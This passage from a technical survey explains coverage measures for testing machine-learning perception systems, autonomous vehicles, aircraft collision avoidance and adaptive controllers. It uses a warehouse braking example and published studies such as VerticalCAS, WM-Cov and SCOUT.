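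One encoder for colour pictures has 63 useful latent variables. Dividing each into 20 ranges gives about 9 × 10⁸¹ combinations of all 63, but only about 318 million combinations of three variables at a time, before removing impossible ones.

Dola, McDaniel and colleagues (2024), in *CIT4DNN*, use the same idea to generate tests. They choose combinations of latent values, including rare ones, and turn them into images. They report that these tests are more varied than those from earlier generators.

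### Evidence for learned features

Dola and colleagues used images of simple shapes, whose true features are known, to check whether their measure responds to the variety of images rather than their number. They compared adding images with a new feature value to adding roughly nine times as many images with the values already present. In 585 of 750 comparisons, the smaller, more varied addition raised three-way coverage more. In one case, about 12,000 images of shapes in a new size raised median coverage from 60.64% to 70.93%, while about 221,000 more images of shapes in the old sizes raised it only to 63.16%.

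The measure did not show this advantage for the angle of the shapes. A square looks the same after a quarter turn, so many different angles produce identical images.

Dola and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.99 to 1 between coverage and the number of misclassified images. However, each test set in a series contained all of the previous one, so size alone could explain the correlation. The experiment does show that misclassified images occur throughout the range of latent values.

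Byun and colleagues controlled for size. From large pools of pictures, they selected up to 10,000 that increased coverage and compared the results with random selection. They also tried selecting the pictures the network was least certain about. The following results are for the smallest network on each task.

| Share of selected tests that revealed a failure | Random | Manifold coverage | Network's uncertainty |
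|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 11.0% | 7.1% | 41.0% |
| Colour pictures | 11.4% | 11.5–11.7% | 24.5% |
| Steering a car | 16.0% | 34.5–46.7% | 65.6% |

Coverage helped with only one of the three tasks, steering. The steering pool came from different circumstances than the training data, and Byun and colleagues suggest this favoured criteria that reward new kinds of images. Uncertainty worked better on all three tasks, and combining it with manifold coverage made it less effective.

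But a team can use uncertainty only to rank pictures it already has, not to measure how good the resulting test set is. Like surprise adequacy, uncertainty can also be low for a picture in which the system misses a hooded worker.

Measuring coverage of learned features can reveal omissions in a test set that mutation testing misses. Dola and colleagues split a set of handwritten digits into left-leaning and right-leaning digits. The left-leaning digits detected every inserted fault, as did the full set, but their three-way coverage of the learned features was 36.34%, compared with 59.34% for the full set.

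These percentages depend on the encoder and the number of ranges. Dola and colleagues chose 20 ranges partly because that number kept the standard test sets below 80% with every encoder they tried. A figure of 59% is therefore useful for comparing test sets measured with the same settings, but not for deciding whether a test set is adequate.

### Coverage of outputs

Output coverage, or co-domain coverage, divides the system's outputs into classes. For the braking controller, the obligations might be no braking, gentle braking, firm braking and an emergency stop. If no test causes an emergency stop, the tester knows what is missing without having listed every situation that could cause one.

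*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) allows factors to come from outputs as well as inputs, so a tester can count combinations of both. If the camera network can report each of the four obstacle types as present or absent, it has 16 possible outputs. A test set with only one obstacle in each picture would never test the combination "person and pallet".

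To measure output coverage, the tester has to decide whether to count the correct answers or the network's actual answers. If the network misses a hooded worker in a picture, that picture covers "person" by the first count and "nothing there" by the second. Counting actual answers can reveal that a network never reports a person. Output coverage is still a coarse measure, because one emergency stop for a pallet on a dry floor covers the "emergency stop" output, however many other causes a stop can have.

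### Comparing training data with test data

For a learned component, the tester can measure the coverage of the training data as well as that of the tests. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, proposed comparing the two sets by the combinations they contain. The measure is set-difference coverage:

set-difference coverage = combinations in the test data but not in the training data ÷ combinations in the test data

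Training and test data can be compared by the share of feature combinations in the tests that are missing from the training data. This share is 0 if the training data contain every combination in the tests, and 1 if they contain none. Suppose there are 160 possible pairs of feature values, and a vehicle's network is trained on pictures that contain 120 of them. The test pictures contain 150 pairs, of which 110 are also in the training pictures. The other 40 are new to the network, so the share is 40/150, or about 27%.

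Those 40 pairs test whether the network can handle combinations missing from its training data. If it does much worse on them, the team knows which pictures to collect. Swapping the two data sets in the formula shows that ten of the 120 training pairs, or 8%, do not appear in the tests, so nobody has checked whether the network learned them.

The evidence that combinatorial coverage predicts performance is mixed. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) cites a finding that a data set with greater coverage produced a better model. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) reports that the usefulness of combinatorial coverage depends heavily on the data set.

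One weakness is that a combination counts as covered whether it appears once or 10,000 times. A single picture of a person in the dark among 50,000 others may have almost no effect on the network's weights. In *Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance*, Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how often combinations appear in training data. In a pilot study on one public data set, uneven frequencies could improve or worsen performance. Standard methods for ranking the importance of features did not predict the effect, and adding more data did not always remove it.

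### Completeness and representativeness

A data set is complete if it contains every kind of case that matters for the intended use. It is representative if those cases occur in the same proportions as in actual use. The sixteen tests are complete for pairs of feature values, but a quarter of them are on ice. If only 1% of the vehicle's stops are on ice, the tests are far from representative.

The mix of floors in a test set affects estimates of how often the vehicle will fail. Suppose it fails on 20% of icy stops and 1% of all others. A large test set with equal numbers of stops on each floor, 25% of them icy, would give a failure rate of 5.75%. If 1% of stops in use are icy, the rate in use would be 1.19%. The tester can correct for this by weighting each floor's result by how often the vehicle stops on that floor in use.

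A representative sample can also be incomplete. If one picture in 1,000 shows a worker in glare, a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no such picture. Weighting can't correct for this, because the test has no results for workers in glare.

EASA's research project on learning assurance, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), looked for practical ways to assess both properties. *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, 2024) identifies more than fifteen factors that influence them, grouped into technical requirements, development processes and other aspects of data quality. The project team tried methods on small data sets, then larger ones, and finally three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

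None of the methods isolated even a few of the influencing factors, and most were not designed to measure completeness or representativeness directly. Galibert and colleagues obtained results for images and tables of numbers, but no useful ones for speech. They conclude that no single method is enough and that experts have to interpret the results.

One recommendation is to base the coverage assessment on both the operational design domain (the stated operating conditions) and the trained model. The team can use the operating conditions to decide in advance what data to collect. It can then adjust the data if the trained model's behaviour reveals problems that nobody anticipated, such as poor results on one kind of picture.

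### Unfamiliar inputs, unnamed features and hidden subgroups

Input distribution coverage filters out meaningless pictures so that they don't raise the score. The encoder assigns latent values even to random noise, and without the filter the tester would count them. *TEASMA* (2023), which describes the method, notes that the latent variables are usable only for inputs that resemble the encoder's training data.

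But unfamiliar pictures can still be relevant. When Dola and colleagues changed the brightness of handwritten digits, the filter rejected the vast majority of the altered pictures. If the vehicle's training pictures contain no glare, a filter might reject pictures taken near a sunlit loading door that the vehicle passes every day. Coverage could then be high because the method had discarded the most important tests. The number of pictures accepted also depends on the filter. Of 2,000 generated colour pictures, three filters accepted 1,628, 1,686 and 1,845.

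A tester should therefore compare the rejected pictures with the operational design domain. If a picture shows conditions in which the vehicle is meant to work, the training data have a gap. Otherwise, the picture may still help check that the vehicle stops safely.

Features that nobody named are harder to find. As with requirements coverage, a test set can cover all 1,024 combinations of the vehicle's five factors without including a hooded worker. A learned feature might separate hooded workers from others if the training pictures include some and the encoder preserves the difference. To save training time, Dola and colleagues shrank one collection of photographs from 224 to 32 pixels on each side before training the encoder, a 49-fold reduction in pixels that could easily make a hood impossible to see.

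The factors also describe a single stop, so they omit the order of events.

A value on the list can also count as covered when the tests miss a subgroup on which the network fails. For example, a picture of a bareheaded visitor covers "person on an icy floor", although the people who work in the cold store wear hoods. Byun and colleagues measured how closely their test sets matched the training data, but they compared only the pictures' labels, which would not reveal a missing subgroup.

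Once the team knows about the problem, it can split "person" into "hooded person" and "bareheaded person". The number of pairs rises from 160 to 176, and covering them takes at least 20 tests. *Data Assurance for AI Test and Evaluation* lists a 2025 paper that applies coverage metrics to a similar problem, bias in face-recognition data.

The tester then needs enough pictures of each subgroup to detect failures. If the network misses 30% of hooded workers, a single picture of one covers the new value but has a 70% chance of not revealing the problem. With ten independent pictures, that chance falls to about 3%, although coverage is the same.

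## Coverage of operating conditions and scenarios

The five factors in the warehouse example can record that a person is ahead of the vehicle, but not whether that person stands still, walks away or steps out from behind a rack. Testers of vehicles and aircraft therefore also count operating conditions, situations and scenarios.

### Three measures on one vehicle

Operational design domain (ODD) coverage is the share of the domain's conditions, or of their combinations, that appear in the tests. A warehouse with four kinds of floor and four kinds of lighting, for example, has 16 combinations.

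The other two measures depend on the distinction between scenes, situations and scenarios, which *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) takes from earlier work on automated driving. A scene is a snapshot of the surroundings and everyone in them. A situation consists of the circumstances that matter to the vehicle's decision at that moment, given its goals. A scenario is a sequence of scenes, with the actions and events that connect them.

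Alexander, Hawkins and Rae proposed situation coverage in 2015 for testing autonomous robots. It is the share of possible situations that the tests include, though in practice it is measured against a list of situations. Scenario coverage is the equivalent measure for sequences of events. If the warehouse team lists four situations, each of which can develop in two ways, there are eight scenarios to cover.

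| Situation | Other party gives way | Other party does not |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead in the aisle | steps aside | stays put |
| Vehicle ahead in the aisle | drives on | stops suddenly |
| Vehicle in a side aisle | waits | pulls out |
| Person behind a parked vehicle | stays there | steps out |

The team now has 16 combinations of conditions, four situations and eight scenarios to cover. Three test sets score very differently.

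| Test set | ODD | Situations | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: a person steps aside, once in each of the 16 conditions | 100% | 25% | 12.5% |
| B: each situation once, on a dry floor in bright light, and the other party always gives way | 6% | 100% | 50% |
| C: each scenario once, on a dry floor in bright light | 6% | 100% | 100% |

Sets A and C together score 100% on all three measures. They share one run, so they contain 23 different runs, but there are 128 combinations of condition and scenario. None of these runs includes a vehicle pulling out on an icy floor, where stopping takes longest.

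### Turning a scenario into items on a list

A scenario such as "a vehicle pulls out of a side aisle" is too vague to run as a test. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of scenario that are more precise. A logical scenario gives ranges, such as a gap of 2 to 10 metres when the other vehicle appears, while a concrete scenario gives starting values, such as a gap of 4.3 metres. A tester can run a concrete scenario, but every range contains infinitely many concrete scenarios.

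To get a finite list, the tester describes each run by a few attributes, such as the floor and the lighting, and divides numerical ones into bins. The gap might have four bins, each 2 metres wide. Relations describe where the others are and how they move, such as ahead, alongside or crossing. Outcomes describe how the run ended. One run might count as "wet floor, dim light, gap of 4 to 6 metres, vehicle crossing, near miss".

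The tester can choose everything in that description except the outcome, which depends on the vehicle. If "collision" is one of the outcomes to be covered, a vehicle that never collides can never reach full coverage, and improving its brakes could lower its score. Counting outcomes is useful for seeing what the tests provoked, but the count is a poor coverage target.

The attributes also limit one another. Christensen and colleagues divide an ODD into a taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, and an ontology, which describes how the parameters are related, such as how an aircraft's landing speed depends on the weather. A list of combinations built from the taxonomy alone will include some that cannot occur.

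### What EASA asks for

In the second issue of its concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA asks developers of AI for aircraft to show that their data cover the operational design domain (ODD). The paper contains objectives and "anticipated means of compliance" with them. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026), one of these, DM-08, calls for test data that span the entire ODD and are sufficiently complete and representative.

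A later paper by the same group at the German Aerospace Center, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, explains the related items:

- DA-04 asks developers to write down quality requirements for their training, validation and test data, including completeness and representativeness.
- DM-07-2 describes representative data as data sampled according to the distribution prescribed for the inputs, and suggests statistical tests for checking this.
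- LM-16 anticipates pairwise coverage of the ODD's parameters.

None of these items says how wide a bin should be or how much deviation from the intended distribution is acceptable.

The concept papers are also guidance rather than law. When EASA released the first one, its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* described the paper's purpose as giving applicants "early visibility on the possible expectations of EASA". EASA's proposed amendment on AI trustworthiness, a response to the EU's AI Act, dates from 10 November 2025, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

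### A shorter list for aircraft collision avoidance

In the earlier of their two papers, Stefani and colleagues propose a procedure for demonstrating completeness:

1. Combine related parameters where possible. The type and intensity of rain or snow, for example, could become one parameter.
2. Find out which of the remaining parameters depend on one another, and whether physics gives the exact relationship or someone has to estimate it from data.
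3. Remove combinations that are impossible or that do not matter to safety.
4. Divide each parameter into bins, using narrower bins where small differences are more critical.
5. Count the combinations of bins that contain at least one data point. Turn the empty ones into new scenarios, run them, and repeat until none are left.

coverage = remaining combinations that contain a data point ÷ all remaining combinations

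They demonstrate the procedure on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Five variables describe an encounter.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
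| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine values | 9 | 1 |

The bins at first give 55,296,000 combinations. Stefani and colleagues cut this to 192,000 by reducing two variables to a single bin each. They do this for one variable because the other aircraft flew level in all their simulations, and for the previous advice because they regard it as a way to keep the system's advice consistent rather than a description of the encounter.

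Two rules then shorten the list further. One removes encounters in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to meet in the time left. The own aircraft can climb or descend by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second, and a vertical separation below 100 feet counts as a near collision. With *t* seconds left, the largest relevant difference in altitude is therefore:

limit = 100 + 53.3 × *t* feet, up to 1,500 feet

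With ten seconds left, the limit is 633 feet. With about 26 seconds or more left, the whole range is relevant. The other rule removes encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically. Together, the rules leave 76,416 combinations, 60.2% fewer than before.

Stefani and colleagues compared both lists with 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations. The data covered 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations in one list (3.36%) and 2,001 of the 76,416 in the other (2.62%). Nobody had designed those simulations for coverage, and the researchers think the result is mainly useful for its list of empty combinations, which a team can use to choose what to simulate next.

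The case study exercises only part of the procedure. VerticalCAS has too few parameters to need grouping, and all the bins of a variable have the same width, so criticality does not yet affect bin width. Most of the reduction comes from fixing two variables, which removes 99.7% of the original combinations. Full coverage of the shorter list would not show what happens when the intruder is climbing, or when advice to descend follows advice to climb, since the previous advice is the only variable that records history.

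The altitude rule is safer than the rule about aircraft moving apart. If the other aircraft stays level, the altitude rule holds whatever VerticalCAS advises, because the own aircraft cannot close the gap in time. The rule about aircraft moving apart depends on them continuing to do so, but VerticalCAS can change that. If the own aircraft is below the other one and descending, and the system wrongly advises it to climb, the advice could cause a conflict. This rule alone removes half of the 192,000 combinations, including the ones where such a mistake would appear. Stefani and colleagues maintain that the reduction discards no safety-relevant combination, but for this rule that is true only if the system under test gives sensible advice.

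In another respect, their criterion is stricter than the pairwise coverage in LM-16. The three variables that still have several bins give 11,120 pairs but 192,000 full combinations.

### Bin width and mixed bins

The score depends on the width of the bins. If Stefani and colleagues halved the width of every bin for those three variables, the 192,000 combinations would become 1,536,000. The same data would then cover between 0.42% and 3.36% of them, depending on how the points are spread within the old bins. A team can also raise its score by widening the bins, without running any new tests.

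Bins can also be too wide to separate safe cases from dangerous ones. In VerticalCAS, a bin for vertical speed is 200 feet per minute wide. Two aircraft with vertical speeds at opposite ends of the bin drift almost 100 feet apart in 30 seconds, and 100 feet is the threshold for a near collision. So one encounter in a bin may end in a near collision and another may end safely, but either one marks the bin as covered.

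Stefani and colleagues partially address both problems. Narrower bins for critical values would separate more of the dangerous cases, although someone has to know in advance which values are critical. In their later paper, they fix the number of bins after checking how sensitive the results are to it, and they forbid changing it afterwards to pass. They also accept that a filled bin shows only that a test reached the region, not that the system behaved correctly there. For stronger evidence about each region, the earlier paper suggests inserting faults, as in mutation testing.

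### Full bins with the wrong distribution

The later paper deals with representativeness. For each parameter, Stefani and colleagues first require at least one data point in every bin, then compare the data with the distribution that the parameter should have. One of their measures is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = sum over all bins of *p* × ln(*p* ÷ *q*)

Here, *p* is the share of data that a bin should contain and *q* is the share it actually contains. The divergence is zero when the two match in every bin. If half of the warehouse vehicle's stops should be on dry floors and half on wet ones, but 90% of the tests are on dry floors, both bins are full but the divergence is 0.51. By their own rules of thumb, Stefani and colleagues treat 0.5 or more as a failure and anything below 0.05 as excellent.

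Their second measure, Cramér's V, is based on the squared differences between expected and actual counts. They applied both measures to VerticalCAS and to a related system that advises pilots to turn left or right.

| Variable | Bins filled | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | 100% | 0.0002, excellent | 0.0013, excellent |
| Relative altitude (vertical system) | 89.65% | 1.0382, fail | 0.1682, good |
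| Bearing (horizontal system) | 99.41% | 1.1164, fail | 0.2782, moderate |
| Relative heading (horizontal system) | 95.29% | 1.1599, fail | 0.5563, fail |

The simulated altitudes reach almost 90% of the bins, but most lie within 500 feet of the other aircraft, whereas the intended distribution is spread across 2,800 feet in each direction. Counting filled bins alone would not reveal this difference. However, the researchers chose the intended distributions by expert judgement, and simulations of near collisions can be expected to cluster around small altitude differences. The failure may therefore be due as much to the intended distribution as to the data.

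The chi-squared test, one option given in DM-07-2, was not useful. With so much data, it rejected even the times to closest approach, which match their target almost perfectly.

### Simulated scenarios that may be invalid

A recorded scenario plays out the same way whatever the vehicle under test does. World models are generative simulators in which the surroundings react to the vehicle, so the same request can lead to different events. The simulator may also fail to generate what the tester asked for. A request for a pedestrian on a rainy night might produce daytime traffic with no pedestrian, or a car might brake hard because the simulated road has a gap in it.

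Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, keep separate counts of what the tester requested, what the simulator produced, and what is valid evidence:

valid coverage = requested items found in valid runs that are not duplicates ÷ all requested items

If a tester requests 20 items, the simulator might produce 16 of them, including four that occur only in faulty runs. The simulator has then produced 80% of the requested items, but valid coverage is 60%.

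WM-Cov describes each run by its operating conditions, type of interaction, level of risk, behaviour, type of failure and validity. It then combines the coverage of these dimensions with the coverage of selected pairs of them:

combined coverage = *α* × weighted average of single-dimension coverage + (1 − *α*) × pairwise coverage

Suppose tests cover all four floors, two of four obstacles and six of the 16 pairs. With equal weights for floor and obstacle, single-dimension coverage is 75% and pairwise coverage is 37.5%. The combined figure is 56% if *α* is 0.5 and 67.5% if *α* is 0.8. Readers can't tell from either combined figure which obstacles are missing, so the separate figures are more useful. Cui and colleagues recommend reporting several measures rather than a single score.

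One evaluation used 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, of which 690 (57%) were classed as artefacts, meaning that the simulation caused the apparent danger. Several selection methods then each picked 100 events.

| Selection method | Combined coverage | Valid failures | Artefacts or invalid events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.236 | 15 | 55 |
| Highest coverage | 0.243 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.092 | 100 | 0 |
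| WM-Cov | 0.229 | 99 | 0 |

Random selection scored slightly higher on coverage than WM-Cov, although more than half of the randomly selected events were invalid. This is good evidence that testers should check validity before they count coverage, but weaker evidence for WM-Cov's selection method. WM-Cov subtracts points for events labelled as artefacts, and the evaluation uses the same labels to count the artefacts it picked, so a count of zero is almost guaranteed.

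The labels are uncertain. When Cui and colleagues checked a sample of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly in only 41% of cases. Most disagreements were about which failures were duplicates, while the artefact labels proved reliable.

They also requested 360 runs from DriveArena, a simulator that generates camera images as a driving system moves through traffic. The runs used two driving systems, UniAD and VAD. The simulator completed 174 of 180 five-second runs but only 130 of 180 runs lasting 7.5 seconds. In one group of 15 longer runs, UniAD gave no driving response at all. Cui and colleagues count these cases as incomplete evidence, not as safe or unsafe driving. The trial shows that their bookkeeping works with a real simulator, but it does not test whether higher valid coverage makes a vehicle safer.

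### Relations between road users

WM-Cov assigns each run one type of interaction, but a busy road contains several at once. Mühlenstädt and Bause instead represent each scene as a graph. Every road user is a node, and edges connect those that are leading, following, neighbouring or travelling in opposite directions. The software searches for leaders up to 100 metres away and neighbours up to 50 metres away. It leaves out edges that the others already imply, so if three cars drive in a row, it links the first to the second and the second to the third, but not the first to the third.

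The researchers drew 18 small graphs of typical patterns, with two to five road users each. A scene covers a pattern if the scene's graph contains it, even when other traffic is present. They compared 2,050 scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, with 17,000 real ones from Argoverse 2.0, a collection of recordings from six US cities.

| Pattern | Real scenes | Simulated scenes |
|---|---|---|
| A car leaves the lane in front of another, at an intersection | 8.2% | 0.3% |
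| Three road users with opposing traffic, at an intersection | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| One car follows another | 31.8% | 42.3% |

The first pattern is nearly missing from the simulation compared with real traffic. It would still count as covered in a plain count, as would the other two, because each appears at least once. Even when a pattern in the simulation matches one in real traffic, the details can differ. For one pattern, the simulation had hardly any neighbouring vehicles travelling at 12 to 15 metres per second, although they were common in the recordings.

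Most of the analysis uses graphs of a single moment, so it measures situation coverage more than scenario coverage. A car that cuts in changes from a neighbour to a leader, and only a graph with edges for several moments can show that change. Mühlenstädt and Bause describe such a graph but leave it for later work. Their four relations don't include "crossing", so the warehouse team would have to add it for the vehicle in the side aisle.

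### Coverage labels from a neural network

Matching graphs requires the positions and lanes of all road users. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates coverage from numbers that a vehicle's perception system has already calculated. Its small neural network predicts which of 68 types of conflict a scene contains, such as a rear-end conflict or a turn across another vehicle's path. The types come from a large study of human drivers.

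The researchers had 90,000 scenes from the vehicles of Nuro, a self-driving technology company. They trained a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, on 8,000 labelled scenes and used it to label another 80,000. SCOUT then learned to reproduce those labels from the perception data.

On 2,000 further scenes, the larger model had an average F1 score of 0.84 and SCOUT 0.80. F1 combines the share of reported conflicts that are real with the share of real conflicts that the model reports, and its maximum is 1. SCOUT took 7.3 seconds per scene, the larger model 69.4 seconds, and a person 10 to 15 minutes. Yildiz and colleagues treat the reference labels as human, but most came from an automated tool that experts had designed, so the scores measure agreement with that tool.

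Even a small error rate can distort measured coverage, because a single scene is enough to count a type as covered. Suppose a certain conflict never occurs in 80,000 scenes, but the network wrongly reports it once in every 1,000. The results will then show the conflict about 80 times, and the team will believe it has been covered. Someone should look at a few scenes of each rare type before counting that type as covered.

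SCOUT also depends on the perception system whose tests it is meant to assess, so it may miss a conflict with a hooded worker whom the camera network does not detect. The graphs avoid this problem if their positions come from another source, such as the simulator. WM-Cov could use either method to describe its runs, as long as someone checks that each run is valid.

### Conditions that nobody listed

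All these methods start from a list that may be incomplete. As a rough measure of how complete their own list is, Mühlenstädt and Bause report that its 18 patterns covered 62% of the nodes, or road users, across both data sets. They suggest extracting patterns from recordings automatically. They have also trained a neural network to convert whole graphs into lists of numbers, so that similar scenes end up close together and a tester can look for real scenes with no simulated scene nearby. They have not yet calculated a coverage figure this way.

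Christensen and colleagues go further and derive the ODD itself from recorded data. Each recorded condition gets a score of 1 at its own location, which falls towards 0 with distance. For any new condition, the method combines its scores from all the recorded ones:

membership = 1 − (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …

If two recorded conditions each give a new condition a score of 0.6, the new condition's membership in the operational design domain (ODD) is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The method counts the condition as part of the ODD if its membership exceeds a threshold. When a condition known to lie outside the ODD scores too highly, the method reduces the influence of the recorded conditions near it. The resulting ODD can reflect links between parameters that no expert wrote down, such as ice occurring only in a dimly lit cold store.

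Recordings also have gaps. If the warehouse team records only in summer, low winter sun at the loading door will fall outside the derived ODD. An onboard monitor could detect the unfamiliar light and stop the vehicle, and the team could then add the new data. But the monitor can use only the parameters the team chose to record, and these may not include hoods.

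## Coverage of adaptation: changes, responses and histories

If a tester drives the warehouse vehicle over a dry floor, then a wet one, an oily one and an icy one, the run covers all four floors but only three of the twelve possible changes from one floor to another. It misses the change from dry directly to icy, which is probably the most dangerous.

For an adaptive system, the thing to cover is therefore an episode rather than a condition. An episode has five parts:

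- the state before, including whatever the system has learned from earlier events
- the change, whether in the surroundings, the system itself or its data
- the decision to adapt or not
- the transition from the old behaviour to the new
- the behaviour afterwards

Tests that put a system in one condition at a time mostly exercise the last part.

### Changes and histories on four floors

Suppose the floors have a grip of 0.8 (dry), 0.5 (wet), 0.3 (oily) and 0.1 (icy). After each stop, the braking controller moves its grip estimate halfway towards the grip it has just measured. It has two modes, normal and cautious, and brakes earlier in cautious mode. It switches to cautious mode when the estimate falls below 0.4 and back to normal when the estimate rises above 0.6.

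A vehicle that has been on a dry floor for a long time has an estimate of 0.8. After one stop on oil, the estimate is 0.55. If the vehicle then drives onto ice, it arrives in normal mode. If it stays on the oily floor until the estimate has settled near 0.3, it arrives on the ice in cautious mode. Both tests include the same change from oily to icy, but they exercise different behaviour.

Each of the twelve changes can come before or after the estimate has settled, so there are 24 obligations. The run over dry, wet, oily and icy floors meets three of them, or 12.5%.

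Even the longer list treats some different histories as the same. One stop on oil after a long time on ice gives an estimate of 0.2, with the controller in cautious mode, but one stop on oil after a dry floor leaves it in normal mode. If the tester also records which floor came before, there are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 changes with an unsettled estimate and 48 obligations in all. Each further floor of history multiplies the number of sequences by three, so the tester has to decide how far back to look. This is easier because the controller halves the error after every stop, so older floors matter less.

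A well-chosen order reduces the number of tests. The following run makes all twelve changes exactly once: dry, wet, dry, oily, dry, icy, wet, oily, wet, icy, oily, icy, dry. If the vehicle makes enough stops on each floor, the run also meets the twelve obligations that require a settled estimate. The other obligations require the vehicle to leave each floor before the estimate settles. The tester should record the estimate in these cases, because a single stop sometimes brings it close to the right value by chance.

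Random tests tend to reach all the conditions a system can face long before they cover all the changes between those conditions. In *An Approach for Isolated Testing of Self-Organization Algorithms*, Eberhardinger, Anders and colleagues (2016) tested software that sorts power plants into groups and regroups them when conditions such as the weather change. They modelled the software's surroundings as 3 to 25 states, with a probability for each change between states, and generated sequences of 50 to 1,000 steps. On average, these sequences included more than 99% of the states but only 44% to 52% of the possible changes.

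### Rules, modes and properties

Many adaptive systems follow an adaptation policy, a set of rules about when to change what. In *Testing Adaptation Policies for Software Components*, Dadeau, Gros and Kouchnarenko write each rule with a trigger, a guard and a priority. In one of their examples, a self-driving vehicle can find its position by GPS or Wi-Fi. When its battery drops below 33% (the trigger) while both components are running (the guard), switching off GPS has high priority.

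A test covers a rule if it makes the system carry out the rule's action at a moment when the trigger and the guard are both true:

rule coverage = rules that some test covers ÷ all rules

The braking controller has two rules, one for each change of mode. A tester could also count its modes (state coverage) or the changes between them (transition coverage). The table compares these measures with coverage of the floors, assuming the estimate settles on each floor.

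| Run | Floors | Floor changes | Modes | Rules and mode changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, wet, oily, icy | 4 of 4 | 3 of 12 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Dry, icy, dry | 2 of 4 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

Driving onto ice and back covers 100% of the rules, modes and mode changes but includes no stop on a wet or oily floor. The run over all four floors doesn't test whether the controller returns to normal mode. A tester therefore needs one list drawn from the surroundings and another from the adaptation logic.

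Dadeau and colleagues also take obligations from temporal properties, which are statements about the order of events. For the braking controller, one such property might be "after switching to cautious mode, and before switching back, the vehicle always stops short of obstacles". They turn each property into a small diagram in which events lead from one state to the next. A test covers an event in the diagram only if the run later reaches a point where the tester can judge the property. If the test ends while the vehicle is still in cautious mode, the switch to that mode does not count as covered.

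They tried both criteria on a simulated road where self-driving vehicles form platoons, which are convoys with a leader. Vehicles join and leave, their batteries run down, and a platoon replaces its leader when necessary. A test generator sent random events, such as a new vehicle or a request to join, with long pauses between them. Over 15 generated tests, covering every rule took 1,269 steps on average and 2,991 at most, while covering every property took 1,486 on average and 3,475 at most.

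Many short tests were a poor substitute for a few long ones.

| Number of tests | Steps in each | Total steps | Property coverage | Rule coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 | 200 | 4,000 | 100% | 87.5% |
| 500 | 100 | 50,000 | 100% | 87.5% |

This is probably because some rules apply only after a battery has run low or a platoon has existed for some time, and each new test resets that history. Coverage also depended on the mix of events. When the researchers made events more frequent, including those that force a vehicle to leave its platoon, average rule coverage fell from 100% to 86.1% because vehicles left before the system could reach the states that other rules require.

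Dadeau and colleagues made 13 faulty versions of the system and ran the same 4,000-step test on each to see which faults their checks would detect. Nine versions violated a temporal property, and two others took an action that no rule allowed at that moment. The remaining two passed both checks, although one always applied a low-priority rule and the other never applied a medium-priority rule. The researchers noticed these two faults only by counting how often each rule fired.

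The temporal properties and the rules therefore catch different faults. The experiment used a single test and faulty versions that the researchers designed themselves, so it does not establish that tests with higher rule coverage find more faults.

### How often a rule fires

A rule counts as covered after firing once, even if the system ignores it on the next hundred occasions. Dadeau, Gros and Kouchnarenko, in *Online Testing of Dynamic Reconfigurations w.r.t. Adaptation Policies*, therefore measure its frequency:

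frequency = times the system applied the rule ÷ times the rule became eligible

A rule is eligible when its trigger and guard are both true. The researchers expect every high-priority rule to have a higher frequency than every medium-priority rule, and every medium-priority rule a higher frequency than every low-priority rule.

The researchers built six versions of the platoon system, each with a different way of choosing between eligible rules, and ran each for 100,000 steps. In one version, all eight of the policy's rules fired, but a medium-priority rule fired with a frequency of only 10.6%, compared with 16% and 11.5% for the two low-priority rules. After they raised that rule's priority level in the program, its frequency rose to 25.5%, and the frequencies followed the expected order. Another version always applied the first eligible rule in the list. It applied one high-priority rule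 0.7% of the time and another not at all.

An unexpected order is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault. If a low-priority rule never competes with other rules, the system can correctly apply it every time. Frequencies also depend on the events in the test, so a tester should compare versions of the system on the same mix of events.

### Sequences of surroundings and simultaneous switches

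Software that responds to its surroundings usually works from a context, a list of measured properties. Munoz and Baudry (2009), in *Artificial table testing dynamically adaptive systems*, call a series of contexts a context flow. Context-change coverage takes its obligations from such flows. An obligation might be one change from a given context to another, as with the twelve floor changes, or a sequence of three or more contexts.

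Munoz and Baudry point out that the same contexts in a different order may lead to completely different configurations. But a complete list of changes between contexts soon becomes too long to test. Their example is a web server that adapts to the number of requests per second, the number of files requested and how evenly the requests are spread over those files. They count a million contexts and about 10¹² flows, or ordered changes from one context to another. At a thousand changes a second, testing them all would take nearly 32 years.

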